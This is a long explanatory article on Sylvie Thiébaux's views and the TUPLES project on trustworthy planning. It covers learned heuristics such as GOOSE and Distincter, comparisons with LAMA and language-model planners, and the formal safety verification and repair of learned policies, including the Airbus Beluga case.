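# Sylvie Thiébaux's views on trustworthy and certifiable automated decision-making

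## Who Thiébaux is, what is on record, and what "trustworthy" means in it

Sylvie Thiébaux is a computer scientist who works on planning and scheduling, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with choosing actions, and their order and timing, to reach a goal. She holds posts at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and at the University of Toulouse, where she belongs to the LAAS-CNRS laboratory and to ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute. From 2022 to 2025 she coordinated TUPLES, a European research project on trustworthy planning and scheduling.

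Her ANU home page lists a doctorate from the University of Rennes in 1995, research posts at INRIA in France and CSIRO in Australia, and the directorship of the Canberra laboratory of NICTA, then Australia's national research centre for information technology. She gives her interests as planning, scheduling, diagnosis and search, and their integration with optimisation, machine learning and verification. Several of her past projects dealt with electricity grids. Another, Humanising Machine Intelligence, brought together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. *HEROIC*, a set of research CVs by Thiébaux, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, dates her editorship of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* to 2019. The other editor-in-chief is Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, according to AIJD's *Organization and Governance*. She is also one of four principal investigators of a research chair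 in Toulouse. ANITI's *Hybridizing learning search and combinatorial optimization for industrial decision making* describes the chair's aims as scalability, robustness and realistic industrial problems.

### Planning, on one small delivery

*AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024), on which Thiébaux is the last of five authors, introduces newcomers to a notation in which a state is a list of the facts that hold, and any fact not on the list counts as false. Suppose a parcel has to get from a depot to a shop, and a van is also at the depot. The starting state has two facts, "van at depot" and "parcel at depot". The goal is a condition on states, "parcel at shop", so the van can end up anywhere.

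An action has conditions and effects. Loading requires the van and the parcel to be in the same place; it adds the fact "parcel in van" and deletes "parcel at depot". In general, an action *a* applies in a state *s* when all its conditions are among the facts of *s* (pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*). The next state, *s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), is *s* with the deleted facts removed and the added ones included. Driving moves the van, and unloading sets the parcel down wherever the van is. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, here load, drive, unload.

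One van, one parcel and two places make six possible states, and anyone can find the plan by eye. Ten parcels and twenty places make more than 300 trillion. No planner can examine them all, so it needs a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which to examine first. One well-known method is to assume that actions never make a true fact false, and count the steps that remain. Once the parcel is in the van, the count is two. If the van has driven to the shop empty, the count is three, so the search looks at the loaded van first. The empty van actually needs four steps, because it must fetch the parcel and come back, but the heuristic leaves out the return trip because it treats the van as still at the shop. This underestimate is harmless, because the search algorithm A* is guaranteed to return a shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates.

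A plan stops being useful when something unexpected happens, say a driver who sets off without the parcel. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the system may meet, and for this delivery it takes four lines:

- van and parcel at the depot: load
- parcel in the van, van at the depot: drive to the shop
- parcel in the van, van at the shop: unload
- van at the shop, parcel still at the depot: drive back

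Nobody could write out such a table for a whole fleet. A learned policy replaces the table with a function produced by machine learning, often a neural network, that takes a state and returns an action.

All of this assumes that an engineer wrote down the conditions and effects. A method that reasons over such a description is called model-based, or symbolic. A data-driven method learns what to do from examples or by trial and error. It might learn from a thousand past deliveries, or move a simulated van at random and receive a reward whenever a parcel arrives. A hybrid method puts learned components inside model-based reasoning, or the reverse. For example, the planner above could keep its written actions and learn only the heuristic.

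### The TUPLES project

TUPLES stands for Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations. It ran from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2025, according to Czech Technical University, one of the partners. The other universities were Toulouse, KU Leuven, Saarland and Bologna. The Italian decision-support firm Optit, the Dutch football analytics firm SciSports and Airbus supplied the case studies. In a 2024 conference talk, *From OR to Trustworthy AI*, Optit's Matteo Pozzi put the budget at just under €3.8 million; the figure in Thiébaux's CV is €4.4 million.

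CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, lists three goals for the TUPLES project in its official summary, *Building trustworthy AI for planning and scheduling*. The partners were to develop hybrid methods, find ways to verify and explain what planning systems produce, and try both out on real problems. These problems included moving aircraft parts, choosing a diversion airport in an emergency, buying footballers, collecting waste and running energy plants. The consortium says in a retrospective on the AI-on-Demand Platform that it chose them partly for their "manageable risk", so they are a less demanding test of trustworthiness than the most dangerous uses of planning would be. More than 50 of the resulting papers appeared in leading AI journals and conferences, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *The TUPLES project published 68 publications on Trustworthy Planning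 and Scheduling* (2026).

### Whose words these are

Very little of the record is Thiébaux speaking for herself, and those parts have little to do with trust. Her first-person abstract for the KR conference in 2025, published in KR 2025's *Invited Speakers*, is about learning heuristics from a few small problems and then solving much larger ones. She ends by raising the possibility that learned heuristics may replace model-based ones "in the near future". That claim is about search performance, and she makes none there about safety or explanation. A plenary talk she gave in 2019 was about coordinating household energy systems.

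*From Melbourne to Dublin*, a May 2026 article from the ANU School of Computing, has Thiébaux's photograph at the top, so a reader could easily credit her with views that other people express in it. Charles Gretton, her former doctoral student, says that machines must "deliberate in a safe and trustworthy way", and the roboticist Rahul Shome says that a planning system can explain "why the AI does X but not Y". Thiébaux's own quotations are about how the planning research community has changed, how it welcomes newcomers, and why good planning papers belong at its own conference.

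Papers she co-wrote carry more weight on the subject, since an author is responsible for the whole text even if a colleague drafted it. The closest to a joint statement on trust is *Trustworthiness of AI in Planning and Scheduling* (Gordini, Pozzi and colleagues, 2025), which lists her last of eight authors. They write that symbolic approaches have well-established techniques for checking their behaviour, while data-driven or hybrid ones can be less predictable in unexpected conditions.

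The publication list in CORDIS's *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations* includes at least fifteen papers with her name on them. Most are about learned heuristics and policies, and a few are about explanation. None of the papers with "verification" in the title is hers. This fits the role announced for her at the start, which ANITI's *TUPLES*, from 2022, describes as coordinating the project, contributing to hybrid and explainable planning, and helping with the case studies. She led the work that produced the project's safety proofs, but the proofs are mostly other people's results.

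Nearly all the general statements about trustworthy planning come from project and institute texts. As coordinator, Thiébaux presumably contributed to the official ones, and she is unlikely to disagree with them. But they are consortium texts, written in part to win and account for public money, so it is safer to attribute them to TUPLES or ANITI than to her.

In November 2017 Thiébaux signed *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), an open letter to Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull. The signatories asked Australia to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and said that weapons that remove meaningful human control over targets and the use of force sit on "the wrong side of a clear moral line". In *Dear Prime Minister, we'd like you to join the call*, published in The Conversation, the organiser, Toby Walsh,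 counted 122 faculty signatures, so hers is evidence that she agreed with the letter, not that she wrote it. It is the only call for regulation among the documents considered here, and nothing in her talk abstracts, her home pages or the TUPLES texts concerns catastrophic risk from AI or a pause in its development.

### Five properties and seven requirements

In the official summary, CORDIS lists five properties of trustworthy AI that current planning systems lack: transparency, explainability, robustness, safety and scalability. Pozzi briefly defines four of them. Robustness is stability against small changes in the input. Safety means avoiding the risk of injury or death. Transparency means explaining why the system favours particular decisions, which also covers explainability. Scalability means coping with significant real-world problems.

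Gordini and colleagues trace the project to the European Commission's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which have seven requirements. The two lists overlap less than one might expect.

| EU requirement | In the TUPLES definition? | Elsewhere in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No | Users steer the planner through interactive explanations |
| Technical robustness and safety | Yes (robust, safe) | |
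| Privacy and data governance | No | Nothing specific in the project summaries |
| Transparency | Yes (transparent, explainable) | |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No | Waste-collection trips of fairly equal length |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No | Lower emissions and better working conditions as expected benefits |
| Accountability | No | Nothing specific in the project summaries |

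The definition leaves out five of the seven, though three of those five appear in the work in some form. The most likely reason is that researchers can define robustness or safety as a mathematical property of a plan and try to prove it, whereas accountability depends on the organisation that uses the plan. Czech Technical University complains in its project text that guidelines for trustworthy AI stay "very general and abstract" and leave the technical foundations open. TUPLES worked on the part that engineers can build. A delivery planner could therefore have all five TUPLES properties and still give one driver every night shift, with nobody accountable for it.

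Scalability is the only item with no counterpart among the seven requirements. The Airbus logistics case suggests why the size of the problems a system can handle matters for trust. Two or three teams there plan by hand how aircraft parts move between transport flights, racks and production lines, and they keep large amounts of rack space free in case of surprises. According to Pozzi, an automated planner has to produce or update a plan for three to four weeks of operation within 15 minutes. If it needs a day, the teams will go back to planning by hand, and proofs about its plans won't protect anyone. Guarantees that hold only for toy problems have much the same limitation.

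This is a good argument for wanting scalability, but it doesn't quite make scalability a part of trustworthiness. A pocket calculator that handles only eight digits is still trustworthy on eight digits. The argument shows that people won't use a system that fails at realistic sizes, which matters to the project since the official hope is that trustworthiness will drive "mass adoption". These texts don't clearly separate confidence, adoption and trustworthiness, although people can have great confidence in a system that doesn't deserve it. The psychologists in the consortium seem to have been aware of the difference. One of their studies, on waste collection, examined how much people's trust in an AI system depends on the quality of its results and how much it depends on whether the system agrees with them.

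"Trustworthy" is also less precise than three words often used with it. "Safe" is the most ambiguous of the three, because TUPLES uses it in two ways. Pozzi explains it in terms of injury and death. In its report on the project's first eighteen months, CORDIS explains "safe by design" as "provably compliant with a user-defined property". If the property is that the delivery van never carries more than its load limit, a policy that respects the limit is safe in this narrower sense, regardless of what else it does.

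Verifying the policy means proving mathematically that it has the property in every case the model covers. The proof is only about the model, so if someone entered the parcels' weights wrongly, the van could be too heavy even though the proof is correct.

Certification means that an outside authority accepts, against a published standard, that a system is fit for a stated use. A proof may be only part of the evidence. TUPLES released a more modest tool, a survey that developers use to assess their own planning systems against the EU guidelines. In the final results, CORDIS reports "provably safe" policies for the Airbus logistics problem but does not mention certification. By then, most of the project's technologies had reached readiness level 4 out of 9, which means they work in a laboratory, and some demonstrators had reached levels 5 to 7.

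## Combining explicit models with learning

The main technical argument in the TUPLES texts is that neither of the two established approaches to automated decision-making is good enough alone. Model-based planners are slow on large problems and adapt badly to situations the model doesn't cover, while data-driven systems lack transparency, robustness and safety guarantees. ANITI made this argument when it announced the project in 2022, and concluded that combining the two could provide the efficiency and flexibility of learning and the reliability and explainability of model-based reasoning. The learned parts would go inside existing search and optimisation methods rather than replacing them.

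HEROIC, the Toulouse research chair, starts from a more pessimistic view of learning and explicit models. According to ANITI's description of the chair, learning often needs far more data than industrial problems can supply, explicit models are poorly suited to problems that are hard to describe accurately, and both approaches fail on large problems, especially under uncertainty. In TUPLES, learning already provides the speed, whereas in HEROIC the speed has to come from combining the two approaches. The chair's targets include halving manual replanning in factories and reducing the need to move cancer patients between radiotherapy machines by 80%.

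Both texts are institutional accounts of work that Thiébaux led or co-led. She doesn't give her own account in her earlier plenary talks, since the 2019 talk and the one described in ECAI's *Keynotes* (2020) were both about household energy and the grid.

The weak point in the argument is the step from the two complaints to the conclusion, because a combination could just as well inherit both sets of faults, with an unreliable learned component working inside an incomplete model. Much depends on what the learned component is allowed to decide. The planner GOOSE, which Thiébaux built with colleagues in Canberra and Toulouse, is a good example because its learned component decides little.

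### How GOOSE works

GOOSE learns from a few small, solved problems in one domain (a family of problems with the same kinds of action) and then tackles much larger ones. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024), an overview that Thiébaux co-wrote, describes the steps.

The planner first turns a state into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each object, each fact that currently holds and each goal gets a point. Lines join each fact or goal to the objects it mentions. The parcel delivery described earlier starts with seven points: the van, the parcel, the depot, the shop, the facts "van at depot" and "parcel at depot", and the goal "parcel at shop". Each point's colour shows its kind, such as object, true fact or unmet goal.

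GOOSE then extracts features with the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, which repeatedly recolours each point based on its own colour and its neighbours'. After one round, the parcel's colour stands for "an object that is somewhere and should be somewhere else". The van has a different colour because no goal involves it. The features are the number of points of each colour. If ten parcels are waiting, the parcel's colour occurs ten times, which is how a model trained on two parcels can handle ten.

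The heuristic is a weighted sum of these counts, *h*(*s*) = *w*₁*n*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*n*₂(*s*) + …, where *n*ᵢ(*s*) is the number of points with colour *i* in state *s*. To find the weights, GOOSE uses optimal plans for the small problems to learn either the distance from each state to the goal or a ranking of states. In a ranking, each state on a good plan must score better than the state before it and at least as well as the alternatives at that step. Learning a ranking is less demanding because it doesn't require the distances themselves. In their workshop slides *Graph Learning for Planning*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) compare this to travelling from Toronto to Philadelphia, where you can decide to fly without first working out that the drive takes eight and a half hours.

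Finally, the heuristic guides a greedy best-first search, which repeatedly takes the most promising state found so far, applies every action whose conditions hold there, and scores the resulting states. The learned part affects only the order in which the search examines states.

### Tests against LAMA

LAMA is a model-based planner from 2010 that researchers still use as a standard baseline. Chen and colleagues ran both planners on the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, which has ten domains with 90 test problems each. The test problems had up to about ten times as many objects as the training problems, and each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

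| Planner | Problems solved (of 900) |
|---|---|
| LAMA | 557 |
| GOOSE, learned distances | 502 |
| GOOSE, learned rankings | 520 |
| GOOSE, best settings for each domain | 580 |
| GOOSE, several settings in parallel | 619 |

A single version of GOOSE did worse than LAMA. The results in the last two rows are less impressive than they look, because a user has to know the best settings for a domain and parallel runs use more computing power. GOOSE did better on problems with numerical quantities, where one learned heuristic solved 445 problems, compared with 369 for conventional planners.

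A single learned planner first beat LAMA in 2025. Bai, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2025) reported in *Learning Efficiency Meets Symmetry Breaking* that their planner, Distincter, solved 589 problems, while LAMA, which they reran on their own machines, solved 563. Distincter saves time by skipping states that differ only in the names of interchangeable objects. If two identical parcels are waiting, it considers loading only one of them. Some domains had large margins in Distincter's favour (90 problems to 30 in one about collecting spanners) and others in LAMA's (90 to 48 in one about satellites). Distincter was ahead in four domains, behind in five and level in one, so a different mix of domains could have reversed the overall result.

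In *Graph Learning for Planning*, her abstract for the 2025 SAT conference, Thiébaux writes that classical machine learning approaches "vastly outperform" deep learning ones for this purpose. Classical here means a simple model over features that the designers fixed in advance, as in GOOSE's weighted sum, whereas a deep neural network learns its own features. In the 2024 tests, the simple model solved 89 more problems than the network. A slide by Chen and colleagues is titled "Deep Learning is Overrated for Symbolic Planning", and the reasons are practical. Networks need a lot of data, and they are slow, which matters a great deal because the search calls the heuristic at every state it considers. In a later study of the same features, *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025), the best settings likewise kept the model small and fast, though with less expressive power.

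Distincter, which uses a neural network, complicates this finding. Bai and colleagues' per-domain results add up to about 530 problems solved by the network even with no states skipped, against 478 for the best classical model in the same comparison. But Distincter's graph also includes information that GOOSE's left out, such as the types of objects and the facts that never change, so the graph's contents may matter more than the choice between simple models and networks.

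In her abstracts for SAT and KR 2025, Thiébaux suggests that learned heuristics may soon replace model-based ones. This would change only the estimate of distance, and the planner would still search over actions that someone has written down. The results support such a replacement only as a possibility, since LAMA still wins in half the domains and can start on a new domain without any training problems. However, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2025), in *ICAPS 2025 Tutorial on Learning for Generalised Planning*, point out that nobody should expect a planner that treats every problem separately to do well in all domains.

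### What the search protects

Suppose the learned heuristic for the delivery is badly wrong, giving 0 to the state with the empty van at the shop and 9 to every other state. At the depot, the van can either load the parcel or drive off without it, and the search explores driving off first. At the shop, the van can't unload, because unloading requires the parcel to be in the van, so it can only drive back to a state that the search has already reached. The search then explores the state with the loaded van and finds the rest of the plan, which is to drive and then unload.

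The mistake wasted one step. With a whole fleet, a mistake like this could waste hours or use up the time limit. But even with a bad heuristic, any plan the search returns consists of actions whose conditions held, and it ends in a goal state.

A learned policy could make the same mistake, with the van carrying out each action as it is chosen. If the policy picks "drive" at the depot and again at the shop, the van shuttles back and forth until it runs out of fuel. The van has really left the depot, so the policy can't undo the move and try the other branch. If it picks "unload" while the van is empty, that error also goes uncaught unless someone has added a check.

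Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2025), in *Learning for Generalised Planning*, the slides of the same tutorial, put this in two technical terms. A method is sound if every solution it returns is correct, and complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. They list GOOSE as both. ASNets, a learned policy from Thiébaux's group, is sound but not complete: it takes account of which actions the model allows and returns a plan only once it has reached the goal, but it may never get there. (TUPLES also worked on proving in advance that a learned policy avoids unsafe states.)

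Adding learning to a planner can easily remove its completeness, the guarantee that it will find a plan if one exists. Distincter uses a quick test to decide which states are interchangeable, but the test can wrongly match two different states, so the planner may discard the only route to the goal. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and report no case in which it happened. The plans Distincter finds are still valid, but it loses completeness because its learned part does more than set the order of the search.

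### The best plan and the right model

A valid plan may still be a poor one. With two parcels at the depot, the best plan loads both and makes one trip, using five actions. A greedy search might return a plan with two trips and seven actions. A* would avoid this if its heuristic never overestimated, but learned heuristics usually lack this guarantee. In their tutorial slides, Chen and colleagues advise against using A* with learned heuristics.

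In *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026), with Thiébaux as last author, found a way to guarantee that a learned heuristic never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. Suppose one simplified problem contains the van and parcel A, and another contains the van and parcel B. Each needs three actions, but adding them gives six, which is too high because both count the same drive. If the first problem counts a share α of the drive and the second counts 1 − α, the total is (2 + α) + (2 + 1 − α) = 5, which is the true cost.

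In their method, a neural network divides each action's cost among the simplified problems, and its last layer forces the shares to add up to one. A badly trained network can assign some of an action's cost to a simplified problem where that action is useless, which makes the estimate too low, but the estimate can't be too high. Barral and colleagues believe this is the first machine-learned heuristic guaranteed not to overestimate. So far, their best version has solved 137 of 348 problems, while the best conventional way of dividing the costs solved 285.

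No heuristic can correct an error in the model. If the engineer forgot to include that the shop closes at noon, GOOSE can return a plan that is valid under the model but delivers at three. Learning won't reveal the omission, because the training plans came from the same model. GOOSE therefore addresses only half of the original complaint about planners, since it speeds up the search but handles unmodelled situations no better than LAMA does.

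Some of the other hybrid work in TUPLES comes closer to that problem. For energy plants, CORDIS reports a learning method that makes plans robust to uncertain demand, matching the quality of an established technique at about a hundred times the speed. This helps when a number is uncertain, but not when a rule is missing.

### Who writes the model?

The approach assumes that someone has described the actions correctly, but FBK's (2025) announcement of a talk by the engineer René Heesch says that in real settings such models are "rarely available" or "prohibitively costly to construct". The HEROIC text partly acknowledges this, saying that some problems are hard to model accurately.

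TUPLES partly addressed the effort of building models through constraint acquisition, in which a program works out the rules of a problem by questioning an expert. CORDIS reports that machine learning cut the number of questions by up to 72%. With this method, any later guarantee depends on rules that the program inferred from the expert's answers.

### Language models as planners

A more recent objection is that general language models can now plan without a special planner. It is out of date to count planning, as Chen and colleagues did in 2024, among the few AI problems that deep learning and large models have not solved.

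In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new problems from eight of the ten domains in the 2023 Learning Track. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the strongest conventional planner in the test, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 and LAMA solved 204. GPT-5 solved 205, and the older GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152. Models have kept improving since, so newer ones would probably score higher.

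Corrêa and colleagues didn't test GOOSE or Distincter, but their results allow a rough comparison. In the same eight domains, LAMA solved 56% of the problems in the Distincter paper and 57% of those in Corrêa and colleagues' paper, so the two sets seem about equally hard. Distincter solved 64% of the first set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the second. A general-purpose model has roughly matched a planner trained specially for each domain, but it needs a cluster of graphics processors, while LAMA runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds.

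These language models still had an explicit model, because each prompt contained the full description of the actions in PDDL, the standard language for writing planning problems. The test shows that a language model can replace the search, but not that it can work without the description.

Other results are mixed on whether a formal description still helps. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with a pipeline built around PDDL, on PlanBench, a much easier benchmark. GPT-5.4 did far better with the pipeline, solving every problem in three of the four sets. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way.

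The best reply in defense of explicit models is that a program can use them to check a plan from any source. Checking is far easier than planning because the program only has to go through the actions one by one, confirm that each one's conditions hold, and confirm that the last state meets the goal. Corrêa and colleagues did this with a tool called VAL and counted only the plans that passed. A language model combined with such a checker gives the same assurance as GOOSE that its plans are valid, and the combination is itself a hybrid method.

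In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) recommend that a checker block an invalid action before the system carries it out. They let language models act step by step in a simulator and ended each run at the first impossible action, which happened in about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which are old and don't reason at length, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it.

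A checker can reject a bad plan, but it can't establish that no plan exists, which a complete search can do by running out of states to explore. The old models in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. A checker also can't tell whether a valid plan is the best one, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

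The checker also needs a model of the problem, so it doesn't help where writing one would take too much work. A language model could write that description as well as the plan, but if it leaves out the shop's closing time, the checker will accept the three o'clock delivery even though the shop is closed by then.

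## Guarantees for sequences of learned decisions

A checker can examine a finished plan before it is carried out, but a learned policy chooses each action only once the state resulting from the previous one is known. A guarantee given in advance therefore has to cover every sequence of states the policy could produce.

When ANITI announced TUPLES in 2022, one reason it gave for the project was that existing methods for verifying and explaining neural networks "only consider isolated decisions", while the decisions in a plan interact and affect possible futures. "Only" was slightly overstated even then, since Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann published a method for whole sequences in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). But methods for isolated decisions were further along, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still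 ranks tools that check one decision at a time as the most mature.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose each decision is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that 100 decisions in a row are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so nearly two runs in three include an unsafe decision. For the whole run to be safe with probability 0.99, each decision would have to be safe with probability 0.9999, a hundredfold reduction in the error rate.

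Real decisions are rarely independent, because a policy tends to repeat its mistake whenever it reaches the same state. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the share of 100-step runs that are safe can be anywhere from 0% to 99%, depending on how the errors are distributed. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and 0% if every run has exactly one error.

A decision can also be harmless at the time and make a later accident unavoidable. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues give the example of a car going too fast to brake. It hasn't crashed yet, but nothing the driver does now is certain to prevent a crash. A check on single decisions would typically test whether a robot standing right in front of a wall ever chooses to drive forward. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*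 (2024), Jain, Cascioli and colleagues asked instead whether the robot ever hits a wall several steps away.

### What counts as a safe policy

Their definition uses three sets of states: permitted starts, unsafe states and goals. A run begins at a permitted start, takes the policy's action in each state, moves to one of the outcomes the model allows, and stops if it reaches a goal. The policy is safe if no run reaches an unsafe state. In symbols, π is safe if there is no sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ in which *s*₀ is a permitted start, *s*ₙ is unsafe, no earlier state is a goal, and each *s*ᵢ₊₁ is a possible outcome of the action π(*s*ᵢ).

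This approach ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one. Within the model, a safe policy stays safe for any number of steps because it has no error rate to compound. That is a demanding standard where some risk is unavoidable, and Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann have since extended the approach to probabilities in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2026).

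The definition also counts a policy as safe if it leaves the van parked forever, so researchers have to measure separately how often a policy reaches the goal.

### Predicate abstraction, on a van's fuel tank

Most interesting problems have too many states to check one by one. Policy predicate abstraction sorts the states into groups according to which of a few conditions, called predicates, they satisfy, and then analyzes the groups.

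For example, a van with a ten-unit fuel tank might shuttle between a depot and a shop. Each trip uses one or two units, depending on traffic. Under a learned policy, the van leaves the depot if it has at least five units and refuels otherwise, and from the shop it always drives back. The van starts at the depot with a full tank, and an empty tank is unsafe.

The method could begin by grouping states according to whether the van is at the depot and whether the tank is empty. For each pair of groups, a program called a solver looks for a state in the first group from which the policy's choice leads to the second. Leaving the depot can't empty the tank, since the policy never sets off with fewer than five units. But the group "at the shop, tank not empty" includes states with one or two units left, and driving back from those could empty the tank. So there seems to be an unsafe route from the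 depot to the shop to an empty tank.

The next step is to try this route on the real van. Two trips from a full tank use at most four units, so the alarm is false. It arose because the group contained all the non-empty fuel levels. The method therefore adds the question of whether two units or fewer are left. The states at the shop with so little fuel now form their own group, which no route reaches because the van always arrives with at least three units. It gets back to the depot with at least one and refuels if it has fewer than five. No chain of groups leads from the start to an empty tank, which proves the policy safe.

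The proof holds because the groups include every move the van can make, along with some it can't. If none of these moves leads to an unsafe state, the van's real moves don't either. If the suspicious route had been real, the method would have stopped and given an example of how the policy fails.

In the 2022 version, people had to supply the questions by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). They also dealt with a type of false alarm specific to policies, in which the van could make every move on the route but the policy would not choose all of them. They proved that their procedure eventually gives the right answer if the number of states is finite.

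Vinzent and colleagues tried the method on 27 small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, for problems such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles. With 12 hours per network, it proved 14 safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided. The fastest proof took nine seconds and the slowest nearly 12 hours. None of the methods in nuXmv, an established general-purpose verifier, proved any of the networks safe, although some found unsafe routes faster.

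### Trees instead of networks

Jain and colleagues applied the method to policies made of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether there are fewer than five units of fuel, which lead to a leaf that holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and takes the action with the highest total. Trees are easier to verify than neural networks because each leaf covers a simple range of values for each variable, while every neuron adds cases for the solver to consider.

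The trees were trained to imitate neural networks, and in most of the problems they performed about as well as the networks. The solver verified almost all of the trees faster, some within seconds when it had reached no result for the corresponding network after 12 hours. CORDIS's statement that tree ensembles "can be" more than a thousand times faster to verify describes such favourable cases, not the average. The trees need their own safety proof because their safety can differ from that of the network they imitate. In the wall problem, trees trained on an unsafe network were safe because they happened to turn at the last moment, where the network drove on.

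CORDIS also reports speed-ups of 100 to 100,000 times for the project's two verification algorithms, but without a stated baseline the range means little by itself. For one transport problem, the 2023 method found unsafe routes about a hundred times faster than the best nuXmv configuration, but for three other unsafe policies at least one nuXmv method was faster.

Symbolic search may soon replace predicate abstraction as the best method. It stores large sets of states as compact diagrams and explores whole sets at once. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026), it verified more policies in less time on the existing benchmarks for tree policies.

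### Testing and repair

Testing runs a policy and looks for failures. It takes much less computation than verification, but it can't show that a policy is safe unless it covers every possible run. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) steer the test runs by favouring outcomes that seem closer to an unsafe state. They then work backwards along each failed run to find what they call a fault, the decision that left a state from which some policy could still have guaranteed safety and risked reaching one from which none could. If a car turned a corner and accelerated into a wall 27 steps later, the fault is probably the acceleration and not the corner.

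Cascioli and colleagues combined all three activities in a loop that tests the policy, locates its faults, repairs them and finally tries to verify the result. When the policy picks a bad action in some state, an optimisation program changes the scores in the trees' leaves as little as possible so that the policy no longer picks that action there. The new action might also be bad, in which case a later round has to detect it. With 20 trees, the choice of action in a given state depends on only 20 leaves, whereas in a neural network it could depend on almost any weight.

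Six of the 21 reported test problems ended with a verified policy. In most of the others, the policy became safer, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. Repair usually left the policy at least as good at reaching its goal as before. The exception was block stacking, where one repaired policy got stuck in cycles and its success rate fell from 92% to 37%.

### The Beluga result

According to CORDIS, this loop turns unsafe policies for the Airbus Beluga problem into provably safe ones. Beluga transport planes bring aircraft parts to a factory, and racks hold the parts because the factory may need them in a different order. The policy doesn't know which part the factory will request next. A state is called "unsafe" if every rack is full. This is inconvenient rather than dangerous, since planners like to keep at least one rack free for parts that arrive out of schedule.

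Cascioli and colleagues tried three sizes of the problem, measured in jigs, the frames that carry the parts.

| Jigs | Unsafe starts, before → after | Runs reaching the goal, before → after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% → 0% | 85% → 100% | Verified safe |
| 5 | 100% → 0% | 69% → 100% | Verified safe |
| 6 | 99% → no repaired policy | 86% → no repaired policy | Repair ran out of time |

The first row shows why verification is useful. Before repair, from every possible start, some sequence of requests would have led the four-jig policy to fill all the racks. The policy still reached its goal in 85% of simulated runs, so simulation alone might have suggested that it needed only minor improvements.

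The claim is accurate for two small problems. With five jigs, fixing the faults took 45 hours and the proof took another five hours. The team does this work once, before anyone uses the policy, so it doesn't have to meet Airbus's 15-minute limit for making plans. But three to four weeks of real flights presumably involve far more than five jigs, and six were already too many. Both proofs came from the verifier IC3, which the paper cites only as an unpublished manuscript, and not from predicate abstraction.

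Most of these papers come from Jörg Hoffmann's group at Saarland University, often with Jesse Davis's at KU Leuven. None is by Thiébaux, though Marcel Steinmetz, who co-wrote several, worked at her laboratory in Toulouse. The repair paper acknowledges German and Flemish funders but not TUPLES, although CORDIS lists its result among the project's. CORDIS's publication list also includes a different Beluga paper with Thiébaux's name on it, about a decision-making tool for the people who run the operation.

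### What "certifiable" adds

ANITI describes its achievements since 2019 as "trustworthy and certifiable AI" built on hybrid methods, but Thiébaux doesn't mention certification in her own talk abstracts or press quotations. Her role at the institute isn't enough to show what she thinks regulators should accept.

The TUPLES problem closest to certified aviation is flight diversion, which means choosing another airport in an emergency. A proof might show that a learned policy never picks an airport beyond the aircraft's range. A certifier would want to know why this is the right requirement and whether others are missing, such as one about closed runways. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) likewise states that a proof supports a safety argument if engineers can trace the safety requirements to the property they proved.

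The certifier would also ask for evidence that the model's fuel consumption and winds match reality, that the software on board is the policy the team verified, and that the verifier works correctly. The onboard hardware also has to compute the same answers as the laboratory machine, and in time. A retrained policy would need a new proof. For flight diversion, CORDIS lists policy testing but no verification, so even an initial proof seems to be missing.

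Claire Pagetti of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA holds a separate ANITI research chair for such questions, CertifAI. According to ANITI, the chair's two main subjects are running machine learning safely on new processors and formally verifying that the whole system behaves safely. The chair's listed papers deal with collision avoidance, computer vision and emergency landings by drones. Thiébaux isn't listed as a member.

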